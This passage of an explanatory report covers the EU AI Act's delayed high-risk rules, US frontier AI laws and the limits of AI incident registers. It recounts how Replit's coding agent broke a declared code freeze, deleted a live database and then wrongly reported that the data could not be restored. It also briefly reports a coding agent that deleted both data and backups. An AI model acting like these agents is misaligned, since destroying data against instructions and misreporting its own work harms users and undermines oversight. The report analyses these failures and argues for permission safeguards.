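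There are reasonable arguments for self-assessment. Europe has few organisations that could examine thousands of systems, and the developer knows its own system best. Regulators can also demand documents and inspect systems later. But the Dutch case counts against it. Data protection law already prohibited what the office did with nationality, and the inquiry found that officials disregarded legal frameworks in practice. Fines may not deter public authorities much either, because each member state decides whether and how far the Act's fines apply to its own public bodies.

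As a simple outside check, a statistics office could compare the selected claimants with all claimants once a year and publish the result. This would cost far less than a full audit of the model, and it would work even if the developer refused to reveal the indicators.

The Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU governments insisted on this because the treaties leave national security to them. A European army could therefore use a system like Lavender to choose targets without the checks that the Act requires for a model used to choose which childcare claims to examine. International humanitarian law would still apply, but it has no equivalent of the Act's registration, documentation or bias testing. If the army passed its system to a civilian police force, the Act would cover the new use.

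### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

The duties for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, including those that decide on benefits, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. For high-risk AI built into products such as machinery, they will apply from 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry association Leaseurope.

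Systems already in use may have longer to comply. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the high-risk rules apply to an older system only if its design changes significantly, but public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A benefits office that launches a model in November 2027 could therefore run it for nearly three years before the rules apply.

The unofficial guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* calls "the AI Act was delayed" a misleading summary, because the amendments that postponed some rules left those already in force intact and added two bans. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Data protection law still applies, including the rules that the Dutch tax authority broke.

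Supporters of the delay wanted to reduce the burden on companies and deal with what the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) calls "acknowledged implementation challenges." The main one was that the technical standards meant to tell developers how to comply were late. Without them, a company may have to guess what "sufficiently representative" data means and spend a lot of money on the wrong tests. Several governments had also been slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules, and a regulator without staff can't correct a company's mistakes.

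The first argument against the delay is that these systems already affect people. The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?* reports that EU members Denmark, France and Spain, as well as Serbia, also use algorithms to look for benefit fraud, and that critics say these single out certain groups. In May 2026, a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination (NL Times, 2026). The delay also penalises companies that had prepared on time, and the exception for older systems rewards those that launch before the deadline.

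Missing standards are a good reason to delay some duties but a weak reason to delay others. Developers need guidance on how to test data or measure accuracy. But a tax authority doesn't need a technical standard to register its model, tell parents about it or write down what will happen to the people it selects. The EU could have kept the 2026 date for these three duties, which would have exposed the Dutch model soonest, and delayed the rest.

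### American rules for developers and for agencies

The AI Act regulates systems according to their use, with separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. The best-known American laws focus on developers of the most powerful models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the New York and California laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the Illinois one. The White House memorandum on high-impact AI governs federal agencies' own use of AI.

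| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, mainly the largest | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
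| Illinois' SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Independent audits every year from 2028 | January 2027 |
| White House memorandum | Federal agencies | Test high-impact AI, assess its effects, oversee it, offer appeals | April 2025, with a year to comply |

The three state laws would not have applied to the Dutch model, which was a simple scoring system developed by a tax office, not a frontier model. The laws also address a different kind of harm from the Dutch scandal, which built up over years, one family at a time. California, for instance, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

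In one respect, the state laws are stricter on the companies they cover than the AI Act is on a benefits office. Illinois will require an outside auditor to examine large frontier developers every year, whereas the AI Act lets a benefits office examine itself.

The federal memorandum is the closest American counterpart to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and it already applies. But an agency with a model like the Dutch one could argue that its use was not high-impact, because the caseworker's findings were the principal basis for each decision and the model only chose which files to review. The AI Act's rule on profiling prevents that argument. The memorandum also exempts national security systems and lets an agency's own chief AI officer waive requirements, and the White House can change it without a vote in Congress.

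The memorandum's larger gap is that it binds only federal agencies, while states run many of America's benefit programmes, including unemployment insurance and most childcare subsidies. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that wrongly accused more than 20,000 people of fraud. If a state agency built such a system today, neither the frontier laws nor the memorandum would apply. Claimants would have to rely on the state's other laws, the constitutional right to a fair procedure and, as in the Netherlands, someone outside the agency noticing a pattern.

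## How often AI is deployed without adequate safeguards

There is no reliable estimate of how often organisations use AI without adequate safeguards. The Dutch benefits scandal became public because people outside the tax authority noticed a pattern, and nobody knows how many similar systems have gone unnoticed. The available numbers come from public registers of AI incidents, which count only reported harm, and from surveys, which record what organisations say about themselves.

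### How an event gets into a register

Anyone can submit a news story or other public document to the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, and a human editor decides whether it describes a new incident. According to Atherton and McGregor (2026) in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, an incident must be a specific event that caused harm or nearly did, and the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI. Deliberate misuse also counts, such as a scam that uses a cloned voice. Later reports about the same event are added to the existing record.

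Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, gives figures from two registers of AI incidents. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically from news in many languages, and it recorded 435 in January 2026 alone. That is more in one month than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, so the total depends heavily on who counts incidents and how.

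Newer figures from the AI Incident Database also suggest an increase. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports 108 new records from November 2025 to January 2026, and Atherton (2026) reports 148 from May to July. Judging by how the records are numbered, editors added another 109 in the three months between. But these counts are based on when editors added the records, not when the incidents happened. The latest batch includes older cases that editors had been working through, such as a cluster of reports from Kosovo.

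### Why a rising count is hard to interpret

The number of recorded incidents is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harmful events per use × share of harmful events recorded

Registers show only the resulting count, which would be the same for all three versions of 2025 in the table below. The 2024 and 2025 totals are real, and everything else in the table is invented.

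| | Uses of AI | Harmful events per 10,000 uses | Harmful events | Share recorded | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 million | 10 | 10,000 | 2.3% | 233 |
| 2025, if people used safer AI much more | 30 million | 5.2 | about 15,500 | 2.3% | 362 |
| 2025, if only reporting improved | 10 million | 10 | 10,000 | 3.6% | 362 |
| 2025, if AI became more dangerous | 10 million | 15.5 | about 15,500 | 2.3% | 362 |

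In the first version of 2025, each use of AI is about half as risky as it was the year before, but there are as many harmful events as in the version where AI became more dangerous. The count of recorded incidents doesn't measure the risk per use, which a hospital needs to know when deciding whether to buy a tool, or the total number of harmful events, which a government needs to know when deciding how many inspectors to hire.

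All three factors probably changed in 2025, and nobody has measured any of them well. The OECD (2025) notes that incidents have fallen as a proportion of all news about AI. That is some evidence against a surge in failures, but the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used. A wave of articles about stock prices, for example, would also lower the proportion. Self-driving cars are easier to assess because their operators can count the miles driven. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating incident counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. They also expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, famous companies and reports in English, and to miss harm inside private organisations.

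### The database that Replit's agent deleted

The records also contain little information about safeguards, as one well-documented case shows. Replit is a platform where people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin used it to build an app for his company, SaaStr, which runs a community for software entrepreneurs. After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database.

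According to SaaStr's own account, the agent could change the live data directly because Replit used a single database for both testing and real use. Lemkin had not realised this. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing should change, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

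The agent then reported that Lemkin couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded. Fortune (2025) quotes the agent's statement that it had "destroyed months of work in seconds," although Lemkin had been building the app for nine days. News reports also repeated its statement that it had "panicked" as if this explained what had happened. Since the agent's output was wrong about the backup, it isn't good evidence of why the agent acted as it did.

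The missing safeguard was a limit on the agent's permissions. Software teams usually keep live data separate from the copy they use for testing, so that a mistake in testing can't affect customers. Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction, so it worked only if the model followed it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the power to authorise an action must be held outside the model. They would let agents take low-risk actions automatically, require a person to confirm medium-risk ones, and require independent verification for high-risk ones, which would surely include deleting a live database.

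Nobody checked or authorised the deletion before it took effect, and it happened too quickly for Lemkin to stop it. The backup worked as a safeguard, but it would not have helped if he had believed the agent.

Replit responded quickly. In a 20 July post quoted by NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had started separating test databases from live ones. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit improved its tools for restoring data, gave the agent access to their documentation, and announced a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risking any changes. SaaStr welcomed most of this but pointed out that a planning mode doesn't enforce a code freeze.

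According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. However, if the agent removes a column from the test database, that change reaches the live one when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. This is a sensible check, but many people choose vibe coding because they can't program, and they may not understand what they are approving.

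In March 2026, another coding agent deleted live data, and this time it deleted the backups too. Backups protect against an agent's mistakes only if the agent can't delete them. The OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) reports that Alexey Grigorev, who runs the online community DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code to move a website between servers when the agent deleted the data.

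### What the records say and leave out

Both registers included the Replit case, but neither entry is a good guide to what went wrong. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), whose text is AI-generated, refers to "permanent data loss," although Lemkin recovered the data. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* combines five news reports into one record. Software classified its main cause as the AI and its risk type as a lack of capability or robustness. That isn't wrong, but it omits the shared database, the part Replit could fix within days.

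Counting the incidents caused by missing safeguards would therefore require rereading the underlying reports, which would be slow. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that its team uses language models to classify the database's incidents because human review is becoming impractical as the number of reports grows.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that AI incident registers define an incident differently. The OECD's definition requires actual harm. The AI Incident Database also accepts near harm, and a third register, AIAAIC, includes public events that could cause harm. Suppose an agent is about to delete a hospital's records when a technician happens to notice and disconnects it. The AI Incident Database could record this as a near-harm incident, but it would not meet the OECD's definition.

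If the hospital's own permission system had blocked the agent's command, the event would usually not count as near harm in the AI Incident Database either, because a built-in safeguard had worked as designed. This rule keeps out trivial events, but it also means the database records safeguard failures and hardly any successes, so it can't show how often safeguards work. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near-miss reports, but no widely adopted system does this for AI.

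It is also unclear whether one faulty model that harms people in many places should count as one incident or many. The Dutch benefits scandal affected tens of thousands of families, but it could count as one incident, just like the loss of Lemkin's database.

### What organisations did after the harm

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) covers 9,705 entries from the same three registers. For each entry, a language model read one news article and listed any reported responses to the incident. The model found no reported responses in 2,803 entries (29%). That share ranged from 5% in the AI Incident Database to 35% in the OECD's monitor. The difference probably reflects how the registers choose articles more than how organisations behave. Some of the articles also did not describe an AI incident.

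The model then sorted the responses in the remaining entries into categories. An entry could belong to several of them.

| Reported response | Share of classified entries, depending on the register |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation or other financial and market measures | 13–16% |
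| Denial or refusal to act | 3–4% |

If the entries without a reported response are included, articles reported that someone had restricted or withdrawn the system in only about 14–18% of cases. The study can't show whether organisations usually leave a harmful system running, because companies rarely announce that they have retrained a model or changed a permission, whereas journalists readily report lawsuits. The study also used only the first article linked to each entry, so it would often have missed a withdrawal that came a month later. The low figure for denial is probably an underestimate too, because journalists have little to write about when a company stays silent.

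The boundaries between the categories are unclear. Two people who independently labelled 300 of the entries chose exactly the same labels for only 81. The model's labels matched each person's more often than the two people's labels matched each other, which suggests that it labelled entries about as well as a person would. Popchanovska and colleagues say they recorded the responses that were reported, without checking whether anyone had carried them out or whether they had helped. The Replit case is unusual in that the company's documentation describes the new limit on its agent.

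### What organisations say about their own safeguards

Surveys can reach organisations that have never been in the news. The 2023 national survey of US hospitals is among the best evidence for a single sector, and it implied that about a quarter of them used predictive models without testing their accuracy locally. The AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed business leaders in a wider range of industries in 2024 and 2025. The respondents came from several regions but not from China. McKinsey advises companies on AI, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, though it isn't obvious which way that would bias the answers.

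In one survey, the share of organisations without any policy on responsible AI fell from 24% to 11% in a year. This is progress, but a policy is a safeguard only when organisations apply it. Organisations averaged 2.3 on the survey's four-point scale, where 2 means they are still integrating responsible practices and 3 means all necessary practices are in place.

The most relevant question asked which risks organisations considered relevant and which they were actively mitigating:

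| Risk | Considered relevant, 2025 | Actively mitigated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 72% | 61% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions by AI | 44% | 29% |

If every organisation that mitigates a risk also considers it relevant, about a third of those worried about unintended actions by AI are doing nothing about them, compared with about 4% for inaccuracy. Organisations seem much better prepared for inaccurate answers than for unintended actions, which were the problem at Replit. Some of those not mitigating the risk may not have given any agent access to important systems yet. In the same survey, 62% named security and risk concerns as a main obstacle to using agents at full scale, so many are evidently holding back.

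In 2025, 8% of organisations reported an AI incident, the same share as in 2024, when the AI Incident Database had far fewer entries. Better reporting or wider use may therefore explain part of the database's growth. The 8% figure also suggests that the database misses most incidents. If just 100,000 organisations worldwide used AI and 8% of them had an incident, that would be 8,000 organisations, compared with 362 recorded incidents. Among organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, and the share that rated their own response as excellent fell from 28% to 18%. These changes are less certain because even if the survey had 1,000 respondents, 8% would be only 80 organisations.

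The 8% figure may be too low. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. A company that relies on automated monitoring alone might miss many of its failures and honestly answer that it had none.

The AI Index's results don't show how many organisations test each system before using it, or how many could shut one down without halting an essential service. Asking them might not help much, since Lemkin would probably have said in good faith that his live data was safe. A regulator or an insurer could learn more by inspecting 200 randomly chosen organisations that use AI agents. Inspectors would check whether an agent can delete live data without a person's approval, and whether staff can restore a backup that the agent can't reach. If 40 of the 200 failed, the failure rate among all such organisations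 would probably be between 15% and 26%. Repeating the inspection a year later with a new sample would show whether the rate was falling, even if the number of reported incidents kept rising.
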